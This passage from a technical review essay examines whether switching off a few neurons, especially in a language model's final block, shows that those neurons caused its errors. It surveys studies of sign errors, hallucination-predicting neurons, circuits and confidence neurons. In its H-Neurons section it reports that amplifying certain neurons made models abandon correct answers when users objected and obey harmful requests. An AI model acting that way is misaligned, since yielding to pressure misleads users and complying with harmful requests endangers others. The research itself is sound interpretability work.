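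The study also proposes that an edit will work on layers that push towards minus whatever the model is about to write, but that layers that strengthen whichever sign is already ahead will resist it. Llama's final block is clearly of the second type, yet the edit reversed 81% of Llama's wrong minuses on integrals. The size of the sign's lead looks like a better predictor of whether an edit will work than the type of layer.

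Phi's random controls are harder to explain. Editing five random layers lowered the lead on determinants by 2.70 logits on average, while editing the chosen layers lowered it by 0.19. This suggests that layers outside the chosen set also help determine the sign.

Another of Phi's figures looks inconsistent. In a final block, removing an MLP's push towards a sign should lower the lead by about the size of that push. In Llama the two figures are close, at 1.72 and 1.79 logits. In Phi the push averaged 1.16 logits, but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.17. Rescaling by the last normalisation is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Until someone explains it, Phi's weak response to removing its late layers is less reliable evidence than the results from the other models.

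The study shows that signs depend on several layers, but not that they depend on many neurons. Most of the push towards minus could come from a dozen neurons in each of five layers, only sixty in total. The researchers did not break down each layer's output by neuron.

### The 9.11 error again

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* argues that the mistake in comparing 9.8 and 9.11 also comes from shared parts, although its evidence is much weaker. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reportedly got the comparison wrong when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", and right when the prompt simply ended in "Answer:". Since the model could evidently make the comparison, the paper looks for what differed between the two runs.

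It found few differences in which parts of the model were active. An automated search for the most important connections returned the same main ones for the right answer and the wrong one. In most of the layers examined, between 40% and 80% of the 20 strongest features from a sparse autoencoder were the same, though the overlap fell to 10% in layer 7. The shared features differed in how strongly they were active, and two of them were 1.5 and 1.6 times as strong in the failing run.

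The eight suspect neurons in layers 7 to 15 were those whose activations rose most in the failing format. Shifting their activations towards the values in the correct run never fixed the answer, even when the shift was ten times the measured difference. One neuron in layer 14 had an activation of 1.80 in the failing run and 1.68 in the correct one. The paper concludes that the neurons are "entangled", meaning that the model needs the same neurons for both answers.

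A simpler explanation for the failed repair is that a neuron that behaves almost identically in both runs may have little to do with the error. Choosing neurons by activation alone, as with the bias score of Martra and colleagues, can also miss the ones that affect the margin. The same paper reports a neuron in layer 25 that was four times as active for the wrong answer as for the right one, which would make it a more natural candidate for ablation.

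The repair that worked replaced attention patterns in layer 10. An attention pattern determines how much a head takes from each earlier token. Copying the patterns of any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads from the correct run into the failing run reportedly fixed the answer, but copying only seven never did, and neither did copying odd-numbered heads alone. This repair copies in information from a correct run, so it doesn't show that removing anything would help.

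These results need replication before anyone relies heavily on them. The design of a transformer does not treat even-numbered heads differently from odd ones. The paper says in one place that the repair needs all 32 heads and in another that eight are enough. An appendix also lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works, but the main text lists it as the one that fails.

The 1,000 successful repairs also amount to a single result, because every run used the same pair of numbers and always took the model's most probable token. Of the four other pairs tested, the model made the error on only one, 10.9 and 10.11, and the repair failed there.

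The shared connections are also weak evidence for this view, because two runs of one model on nearly the same question will rely on most of the same large components. A few neurons inside those components could still cause the error, and Transluce's gain from suppressing verse-related neurons suggests that some might.

### Neurons that predict false answers

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons can be used to predict when it will hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. The claim that models have a small set of "hallucination neurons" seems at first to contradict the view that errors are spread over many units.

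They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every MLP neuron, they measured how large its output was compared with the output of its whole layer:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{\lVert a_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_k a_k w_k \rVert}$$

Gao and colleagues averaged this share over the tokens that contained the answer and trained a simple classifier to predict false answers from it. The training penalised every non-zero weight, so nearly all neurons ended up with a weight of zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. A larger share for one of these neurons predicts a false answer.

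The classifier also worked on questions from other sources. For Gemma-3-27B, it was right 83.6% of the time on trivia, compared with 65.2% for a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, it was right 95.9% of the time. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, for which accuracy on these questions was 43.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

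A neuron can predict an error without causing it. The share also ignores the direction of a neuron's effect, so a neuron could score highly because it responds to uncertainty, or even because it pushes towards "I don't know".

To test for causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful requests. They concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, which leads a model to invent an answer when it has none. Compliance rose only modestly, by about 3 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, so zeroing the neurons should lower it by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues say that simple suppression is not enough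 to control hallucination.

### How specific are the chosen neurons?

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection on two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. They used questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine).

A classifier using 9 of Gemma's 348,160 MLP neurons ranked a random false TriviaQA answer above a random true one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures were 97% on BioASQ, with 8 neurons, and 63% on NQ-Open, with 4.

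But most of the chosen neurons belonged to larger groups of correlated neurons. Across the three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When two neurons rise and fall together, the classifier can use either to make the prediction, so a method designed to select as few neurons as possible keeps one more or less arbitrarily.

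Two further checks gave the same impression. Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled versions of the data, and for TriviaQA the selected neurons overlapped roughly as much as two lists of ten that share six. They also trained a classifier that spreads its weight over correlated neurons, and at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons ranked near the top in it.

No neuron appeared on all three lists. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Even so, the NQ-Open classifier ranked BioASQ answers correctly 81% of the time. Two lists with no neuron in common can therefore pick up much the same signal, as we would expect if many neurons carry it.

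When several neurons are active together, ablating one may leave the others carrying the same signal. But neurons that are active together need not have similar write vectors. One might push the model towards the false answer while another writes something harmless, and ablating the first could then still repair the error. Comparing their contributions to the margin would help show which is the case.

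Zeroing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy, whereas a repair would have raised it. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2% (p < 0.001 in a paired test), and MedGemma's accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues reasonably count this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect as a group. In Gemma, however, the effect was not very specific to those neurons, since zeroing random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%.

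The fall in accuracy doesn't refute the original claim about compliance. The scoring counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that became more willing to say "I don't know" would get no credit for avoiding a falsehood and would lose points for refusing questions it could have answered correctly. Counting false answers and refusals separately would be a better test. The three neurons that recurred across these comparisons are in layers 16, 26 and 29 of 34, so they provide no evidence about the final block.

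### Circuits that succeed where the model fails

A circuit is a part of a model that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour, and they usually test it by ablating everything else. If the same small group of components produced both the right answers and an error, a circuit containing those components should reproduce the error. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model.

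Their main case was GPT-2 small on the task of naming who receives an object. After "Sara and Courtney went to the park. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara". The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the tested circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Only two names were possible, so a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the right answer.

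The best-known circuit for the task keeps 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each at particular token positions, and all of its MLPs. Ablating the other heads is an extreme repair with little net benefit. On a separate set of 26,000 prompts, it corrected 193 of 225 errors but broke about 170 correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the circuit was missing. When they restored 63 pairs of a head and a token position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Adding random pairs instead reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. So the circuit's original heads could not explain most of the errors, and the missing influences came from many places.

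The restored heads produced most of the wrong names indirectly. They changed the signal that determines which name the circuit's original heads avoid, and those heads then copied the wrong one. Feeding only this altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The original heads normally write the right name, so the same heads produced both right and wrong answers, as expected if errors arise in shared units.

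Results varied on other tasks. On hard science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in a Gemma model reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a small model that completes programming documentation, one circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers (69.4% against 65.6%).

Part of the gap on some tasks arises because errors tend to have small margins, so any disturbance is more likely to change them. When Zhang and colleagues counted only right answers with margins as small as the errors', one Llama circuit's agreement on right answers to the hard science questions fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below its 54.9% agreement on errors. On the naming task, however, the gap remained after they matched the margins.

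### Some errors may still be compact

Researchers who favour small repairs can reply that these errors differ from the ones they hope to fix. A model has to write minus signs in many calculations, so the parts that write wrong ones are bound to be useful. But it doesn't need to repeat "Volans" 41 times, or to draw on associations with Bible verses when comparing decimals. Ablating three neurons greatly reduced the loops in Gemma's E4B model, which remains good evidence that some failures have a small cause.

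The naming errors also look less spread out when we trace the information the heads use instead of counting the heads. Most of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the restored heads took from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have taken from "snack", the right name came back in 107 of 137 cases. Many heads contributed to the errors, but they often relied on the same misleading cue. A neuron that responds to such a cue might be worth removing even if the parts that write the answer are not.

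The studies in this section may also have missed small sets of harmful neurons. The sign study edited whole layers, the search for the 9.11 neurons used differences in activation, and the H-Neurons came from a classifier that predicts errors. None of them ranked individual neurons by their contribution to the margin and then ablated the worst, so their failure to find a clean repair is only moderate evidence that none exists.

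The answer may also differ between models that make the same mistake. An edit to two layers corrected more than a third of Qwen's wrong minus signs on integrals without changing any of the correct ones tested. Phi made the same kind of error, but its wrong sign led the correct one by so much that the edit hardly ever changed it.

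## Whether a corrected answer shows what caused the error

Researchers agree that switching off a few neurons can correct a wrong answer, but they disagree about whether this shows that those neurons caused the error. Those who believe that errors come from a few neurons conclude that it does. Others, who believe that errors are spread over many units, reply that the answer was already close to changing and that switching off plenty of other neurons would have worked just as well.

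### Close decisions

Suppose a model gets a question wrong with a margin of −0.1. Ten final-block neurons each contribute −0.15 to this margin, and everything else contributes +1.4. Removing any one of the ten raises the margin to about +0.05, which corrects the answer. A researcher who tests one of them can truthfully report that the model is wrong with this neuron and right without it. The same is true of each of the other nine and of every combination of the ten, so there are 1,023 different repairs.

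Now suppose that the ten neurons contribute as much as before, but everything else contributes only +0.1, so the margin is −1.4. Removing nine of the neurons raises the margin to −0.05, so correcting the answer requires removing all ten. The neurons haven't changed, yet the error now seems to depend on ten of them instead of one. The number of neurons that must be removed therefore depends on how close the decision was, as well as on what the neurons do.

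Each of the ten neurons is a cause in a weak sense, since each lowers the margin. But an explanation of the error should account for why the model gets this question wrong when it gets similar ones right. A neuron that contributes −0.15 to the margin on every question can't explain that difference, even though removing it changes the answer to this one.

### Why beating random neurons is not enough

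Researchers usually defend a repair by showing that removing random neurons doesn't correct the error. A sceptic can object that sorting neurons by a gradient-based score will find an influential set even among random neurons.

A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a final block has 14,336 neurons, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and their contributions to the margin are drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 logits. The ten most negative contributions will add up to about −0.7 logits, while those of ten randomly chosen neurons will usually add up to between −0.13 and +0.13. Removing the ten most negative neurons would therefore correct any error with a margin between −0.7 and zero, and would easily beat the random control, even though no neuron in this block has a specific function.

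In the final block, the score gives a neuron's effect almost exactly, so ablating the selected neurons is bound to work better than ablating random ones on the question used to select them. The comparison is informative on new questions, where the same ten neurons' contributions would add up to roughly zero if they were due to chance.

One answer to the sceptic is to take two similar prompts that lead to different answers and rank neurons by their attribution-patching score, which is the difference in activation between the prompts multiplied by the gradient. A neuron with a large gradient but the same activation on both prompts scores zero, so the ranking leaves out neurons that can affect the output on any prompt but don't respond to anything specific in the prompt.

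This is an improvement, because only something that differs between two prompts can explain why the model fails on only one of them. But it doesn't fully answer the objection. Among thousands of neurons with random differences and gradients, the product of the two will be large for some by chance, so the selected neurons still have to be tested on new prompts.

### Twelve neurons that passed the usual checks

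Success on new prompts can also be misleading. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons from layers 14 and 21, neither of which is the final block. Six were the neurons whose removal did the most damage, and the other six had the next-highest gradient-weighted contributions.

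Zeroing the twelve neurons at the last token of the prompt lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. The effects of the individual neurons summed almost exactly to their combined effect. Zeroing one fixed group of neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals, and the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly constant from question to question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical difference from their average of only 0.12. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model relies on for questions in this format, and there was no sign that it removed anything about Paris.

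These neurons supported right answers, and removing them never reversed an answer, so the experiment is not a repair. But neurons that lower the margin by a similar amount on every question could pass the same checks. Removing them would have a larger effect than removing random neurons, and the effect would carry over to new questions, without explaining why the model failed on some questions and not others. Mean ablation, or replacing their activations with those from other questions, would identify such neurons.

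### Changing what a model tends to answer

Some ablations correct errors by making one answer less likely in general. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* that when there are only two possible answers, any set of neurons that shifts the balance between them will look specific to one. They studied language models that classify speakers as cognitively healthy or impaired from audio of them describing a picture. In each model, they looked for MLP neurons that were active more often for one group than for the other, and zeroed the top 0.5%.

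In a model called Kimi-Audio, zeroing the neurons associated with healthy speakers reversed 88% of the correct "healthy" judgements. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer reversed 16%. Zhao, Sun and colleagues also used the stricter control that the section on ranking recommended, with random neurons that were about as active as the selected ones. Of the eight selected sets with the strongest effects, six still did significantly more than these. (The results varied a lot between models, and only 7 of all 24 selected sets clearly beat ordinary random ones.)

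The selected neurons evidently have a lot of control over the answer, but they carry no special information about the speaker. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of random neurons could tell impaired from healthy speakers about as well as classifiers trained on the selected ones. Ablating the selected neurons mostly made the model more likely to call any speaker impaired, so it would probably also correct a case where Kimi-Audio had mistaken an impaired speaker for a healthy one.

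Most of this influence came from token positions before the last one. A final-block neuron can affect the next token only from the last position, because no later attention layer can carry its output to later positions. So most of the influence must come from earlier blocks.

Research on tool use found a similar pattern. Language models can call outside programs, such as a calculator or a search engine, and sometimes try to call one that does not exist. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters made this mistake 53.4% of the time in one test. The researchers selected neurons by their contribution and steered them, pushing their activations in a fixed direction instead of ablating them. At the strongest settings, pushing one way cut the error rate to zero, and pushing the other way raised it to 88.6%. Pushing the same number of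 random neurons in the same layers resulted in a rate of 58.0%.

This result is strong evidence that the neurons control how readily the model calls tools, but weaker evidence about what caused the error. The model may have called non-existent tools because these neurons were too active. Or it may have failed to detect that no suitable tool existed, in which case making it less likely to call any tool would hide the failure without fixing its cause. Counting how many appropriate calls the model still makes would help distinguish between these explanations.

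The same research gives another reason to select neurons by their contribution. Steering the neurons most useful to a classifier for predicting errors had no clear effect beyond that of the controls (p = 0.238).

### Different neurons, same changed answer

If several separate sets of neurons can each change an answer, no single set is *the* cause. Yavuz tested this, starting from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B had correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons associated with the film, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 91%. This shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needed all 18, or whether removing other neurons would also have changed the answer.

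Yavuz wrote 20 questions of this kind, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For this one, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answered about half the questions correctly. For each usable question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is, whose answer is "Simba".

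With all twelve replaced, the models preferred the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. Twelve random neurons never had this effect. Since twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test every one:

| Model | Questions on which all twelve neurons changed the answer | Neurons in the smallest set that was enough | Questions with two separate sets that were each enough |
|---|---|---|---|
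| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

In 17 of 28 cases, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each change the answer. The true number may be higher, because Yavuz looked for alternatives only among the twelve chosen neurons.

Separate sets were more common when the decision was close, as we should expect from the arithmetic of the ten neurons. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases above that. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

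The neurons were much more specific to their question than the ones for capital cities. On reworded versions of a question, the strongest subsets were nearly always the same. When Yavuz used the twelve neurons for one question on another question, they lowered the margin by a median of only 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question. (Anything above 100% reverses the preference.)

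Even so, replacing the neurons' activations with values from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85% to 92%. The neurons therefore did not simply represent Simba. Much of the effect came from disrupting the right answer, which almost any values from another question would do.

Yavuz used few questions, small models and only one random set per question, and neither experiment was confined to the final block. The interventions also broke right answers instead of repairing wrong ones. The reverse would be interesting to try, because the models' natural mistakes on these questions were typically of the same type. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* takes place might answer "Denmark". Correcting several such mistakes by replacing a few activations would provide evidence about errors that models really make.

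A set of neurons that is enough to control an answer isn't necessarily the only one that would work, but finding it is still useful. Arora and colleagues controlled verb agreement with about a hundred neurons, which is remarkably few for the purpose, whether or not another hundred would also work.

### A ranking can be stable and wrong

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that a ranking method has found something real about a model if it consistently picks the same neurons. The study used seven methods and five models, and ranked the rows of weight matrices in the attention and MLP parts of every layer. Each row produces one number, so zeroing it is similar to removing a neuron, but the study zeroed 30% of all rows at a time, a far larger change than any small repair.

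A good ranking should put expendable rows at the bottom and vital ones at the top. To check this, they removed the bottom 30% and, separately, the top 30%, and measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give a perplexity of about 128,000. To measure stability, they compared the ranking based on 8 text samples with the one based on 128. These are the results for four of the methods on that model:

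| Ranking method | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity without the "least important" rows | Perplexity without the "most important" rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda (size of weights times size of inputs) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Relevance propagation (shares the output score out backwards, layer by layer) | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |

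Wanda's ranking was the most stable and also the worst. It hardly changed with more data, yet removing the rows ranked least important left the model worse than random guessing. Weights stay the same whatever text the model reads, so a method based largely on weights will give a consistent ranking whether or not that ranking is useful.

Eswar and colleagues score each method by the gap between the two perplexities, which makes relevance propagation both the best of the four and the least stable. This measure is weak because a model with a perplexity of one million is already useless, so it hardly matters if another removal raises it to eight million. The damage from removing the "least important" rows is more informative, and by that measure integrated gradients did much better than relevance propagation.

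A further control, in which Eswar and colleagues removed random rows but took as many from each layer as the method had, helps explain that difference. For integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301 with the random rows removed and 98 with the method's own, so the method had chosen good rows within each layer. For relevance propagation, the random rows gave 459, which is better than the method's own 830. On this test, relevance propagation had found layers where removal does little harm, but it chose rows within them no better than chance.

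Eswar and colleagues call a ranking faithful if its top rows are sufficient for an effect and random rows from the same layers are not. They deliberately don't claim that the rows are necessary or that no others would work. In their tests on refusals, largely different sets of rows could produce the same behaviour, which supports this caution. So if a repair method picks the same ten neurons from every sample of errors, that is not evidence that those ten caused the errors.

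### A fault with a known cause

Nobody knows the true cause of a natural error in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a repair has found it. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* by damaging a model themselves. In layer 30 of Qwen3.5-27B's 64 layers, they overwrote eight entries of every MLP neuron's write vector with very strong noise. The original model solved 117 of 200 mathematics problems, and the damaged copy solved none.

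They then asked the undamaged model to repair its damaged copy, telling it that some weights were corrupt but not which ones. The model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and no more than 162 times in any other. But the model concluded that the damage was widespread, so it capped the largest weights in 20 matrices, 19 of which were undamaged.

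This repair fixed 66 problems and broke none, a result that chance could hardly produce. Judged by its success alone, it would seem to confirm that all 20 matrices had been at fault. Fan and colleagues then tested the parts separately:

| Change to the damaged copy | Problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| All 20 matrices capped | 66 |
| Only the damaged matrix capped | 110 |
| Only the other 19 matrices capped | 1 |

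Capping the damaged matrix alone almost restored the original performance. The other 19 changes contributed nothing and lost 44 correct answers. A repair can therefore clearly succeed even when most of its parts are unrelated to the cause, and testing the parts one by one shows which ones are unrelated.

The damaged matrix was unusually easy to identify because Fan and colleagues added noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of the weights. They chose that level because noise 20 or 60 times as large had not broken the model in a preliminary test. An ordinary mistake learned in training is unlikely to leave such an obvious trace. The fault was also in a middle layer and affected every neuron there a little, so no short list of neurons could describe it.

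Researchers could easily plant a fault more relevant to small repairs. They could alter the write vectors of ten final-block neurons until the model made a particular mistake, then check whether ranking neurons by gradient-weighted contribution picked out those ten. If many unaltered neurons also ranked near the top, we would know how far to trust the same ranking on natural errors.

### Evidence that would separate cause from leverage

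Random sets are most useful when researchers match them to the selected neurons in layer, number and activity, and check each error separately. Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, do something like this for a different purpose, which is to decide when a model can stop reasoning. They zero selected neurons in the last eight blocks, including the final one, and measure the margin between the token that ends the reasoning and its strongest rival. They repeat this with two random sets and calculate

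$$c = m_{\text{selected}} - \max(m_{\text{random 1}},\, m_{\text{random 2}})$$

$$d = \max_i \left|m_{\text{random }i} - m_{\text{original}}\right|$$

A large $c$ means that removing the selected neurons raises the margin more than removing either random set. A large $d$ means that even random removals disturb the margin. In their mathematics tests, Qi and Jiang act on the result only if $c$ is at least 6 logits and $d$ is at most 0.75. Someone repairing errors could borrow the second condition and set aside any error that random removals also come close to correcting, since general damage could otherwise be mistaken for a specific effect.

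Qi and Jiang also found that a strong response to the ablation distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. They warn that a neuron's effect at one moment does not justify removing it permanently, because it may be useful later in the same answer. Their own attempts at permanent edits did not reliably save computation.

Researchers should also report how many other sets of the same size would have corrected the answer. This takes very little effort for a one-token answer and neurons in the final block of a Llama-style model. For example, if the margin is −0.1 and the repair ablates one neuron, they can count the neurons whose contribution is below −0.1. If there is only one, it deserves a closer look, but if there are three hundred, the correction provides almost no information about any of them.

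To test whether a neuron caused an error, it is better to copy its activation from the failing prompt into a similar prompt that the model answers correctly. Switching the neuron back on in the original prompt only brings back the original error. If a neuron makes the model confuse 9.11 with a Bible verse, the copied activation should push the model towards the same mistake. Copying the activation of a neuron that is equally active in both prompts will change nothing, however strongly that neuron can affect the output.

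The most demanding test is to try the same ablation on new errors, including other kinds of error with similar margins. If the neurons cause one kind of error, ablating them should correct new examples of it, including some with wide margins, but not unrelated errors, even those with small margins. If they merely have a strong influence on the output, ablating them will tend to correct errors of any kind that have small margins. So if the ablation corrects other kinds of error just as often, the neurons probably did not cause the original one.

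## Whether the final block makes the error or only writes it out

A final-block neuron could pass every test in the previous section without being the source of the error. An earlier block may have already computed the wrong answer, and the neuron may only convert it into logits. The distinction matters for repairs in the final block because ablating such a neuron leaves the earlier error in place, and other neurons may also convert it into logits.

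### The same score in both cases

A neuron's gradient-weighted contribution depends on how active the neuron is and how its write vector affects the two logits. It doesn't depend on why the neuron is active. Consider two errors with the same final margin:

| | Margin before the final MLP | Suspect neuron | Other final-MLP neurons | Final margin | Margin without the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
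| Error A | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Error B | −0.5 | −0.9 | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

The suspect neuron scores −0.9 on errors A and B, and ablating it corrects both. But the final MLP changed the leading answer from right to wrong only in error A. In error B, the wrong answer was already ahead before the final MLP.

The margin before the final MLP comes from the same forward pass as the scores, so it takes almost no extra work to check. If it is negative, the wrong answer was leading before any neuron in that MLP contributed. A positive margin is harder to interpret, because an earlier block may have encoded the error in a form that the output matrix doesn't translate into logits. For example, a middle block might mark "9.11" as a Bible verse, which might barely affect the logits until a final-block neuron responds to the mark by raising the logit for "9.11". The margin would then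 be positive until the final MLP, even though the error began much earlier.

The wrong signs in long calculations look more like error B. In Llama, the final block strengthened whichever sign was already ahead.

### Final-block neurons that choose a Sudoku move

The clearest example of final-block neurons making a decision comes from a small model that solves Sudoku puzzles, where each digit must appear once in every row, column and 3×3 box. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-block transformer on 2.7 million puzzles, each written as a sequence of moves. Each move is a single token that names a cell and a digit. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

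Kniazev and Fijalkow looked in the last MLP for neurons that respond to a "naked single", an empty cell where only one digit is still possible. They found 91 among the layer's 3,456 neurons. Each was strongly active only when one particular cell was a naked single, and every cell had one or two such neurons.

They then took 1,000 boards with two naked singles, so that two moves were valid, and mean-ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The logit of that move fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit of the other valid move rose by only 0.66, but that move gained most of the lost probability because it was now the strongest candidate.

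These neurons determine which cell the model fills but not which digit it writes there, because each one raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount. The correct digit already ranked first of the nine before the final MLP in 98.77% of cases, so in those cases earlier layers had determined it.

Whether the same neuron could cause an error therefore depends on which two moves the margin compares. If the model fills the wrong cell next, the neuron for that cell may add more than ten logits to the wrong move, and ablating it could well help. If the model puts the wrong digit in the right cell, the neuron raises the logits of both digits about equally, so ablating it would hardly change the margin between them. Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated neurons that supported valid moves, so they tried neither repair.

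Even the choice of cell relies on earlier blocks. In another experiment, editing the residual stream in a middle layer to represent a digit as already present in the target cell's row, column and box lowered the logit of the move by about 25 and changed the model's top move in nearly every case. Earlier blocks compute which digits remain, and the final neurons produce a move when only one does.

A model trained only on Sudoku may also have neurons with much more clearly separated roles than a language model, which has to use its last MLP for every kind of text.

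### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

Some final-block neurons strongly affect the output without favouring any answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explained how these neurons work in several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). The neurons' write vectors are long but point in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, so they add very little to any logit directly. But they lengthen the residual vector, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its top answer usually stays the same.

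(Researchers often call them entropy neurons, because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different tokens.)

The formula for a final-block ablation shows what removing one should do. The neuron's own contribution $c_i$ is about zero, so the new margin is

$$m' = \frac{s}{s'}\,m$$

where $s'$, the divisor after removal, is smaller than $s$. Suppose it is 10% smaller. Every margin then grows by 11%, whether the answer is right or wrong. The table also shows the loss, the penalty that training minimises. With two candidate answers, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

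| | Margin before | Margin after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +3.00 | +3.33 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Wrong answer | −3.00 | −3.33 | 3.049 | 3.368 |

Accuracy doesn't change, because neither margin changes sign. The loss falls by 0.014 on the right answer but rises by 0.32 on the wrong one. At these margins, removing the neuron would lower the average loss only if the model were right more than about 96% of the time.

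This matches what Stolfo and colleagues found. Neurons that lower confidence slightly increase loss when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong. In one example, GPT-2 Small confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes" in a text about skin treatments, but the text continued differently, apparently because the writer had misspelt "mesotherapy". A confidence neuron activated and reduced the loss on the failed prediction.

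Confidence neurons can make a ranking misleading. If a researcher holds the normalization divisor fixed, these neurons score close to zero, which is the right score when choosing neurons to ablate for a repair. Ordinary automatic differentiation also counts their effect on the divisor, so they score negatively on right answers and positively on wrong ones. Suppose a model has 90 right answers with a margin of +3 and 10 wrong ones with a margin of −3. A confidence neuron then looks harmful on average, and removing it raises the average margin from 2.40 to 2.67 but leaves accuracy at 90%.

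Later experiments support most of this account. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), mean-ablating 30 confidence neurons made models more confident on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same MLP had almost no effect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested the mechanism by fine-tuning GPT-2 models until they worked without normalisation. The confidence neurons then became inactive, as expected.

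The prediction that answers stay the same is only approximately right. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that ablating the confidence neurons made models follow the prompt more often when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The score for switches towards the prompt was between 2% and 6.2% in four models, and highest in Llama-3-8B. In Phi-1.5, ablating these neurons changed the source of the answers more than ablating nearly all of 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

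In a Llama-style model, changing the final normalization's divisor can't reorder the candidates for the next token. So at least in Llama-3-8B, the removed neurons must also have affected some logits directly. Whether switching between the prompt's answer and the one from the model's earlier knowledge fixes or introduces an error depends on which of the two is correct.

Confidence neurons also don't seem to explain why further training changes a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Both versions had largely the same confidence neurons in the last MLP, with similar write vectors, and the paper concludes that these neurons can't account for the difference in confidence. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the same neurons could be more active in one version than in the other.

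Stolfo and colleagues also describe final-block neurons that favour tokens according to how common they are. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones when active. Removing it would correct some errors where the right word is common and the wrong one is rare, but cause some errors of the opposite kind. A gradient-weighted ranking could easily identify it as the cause of the first kind of error, although it applies the same general adjustment everywhere.

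### Self-repair and counterweights

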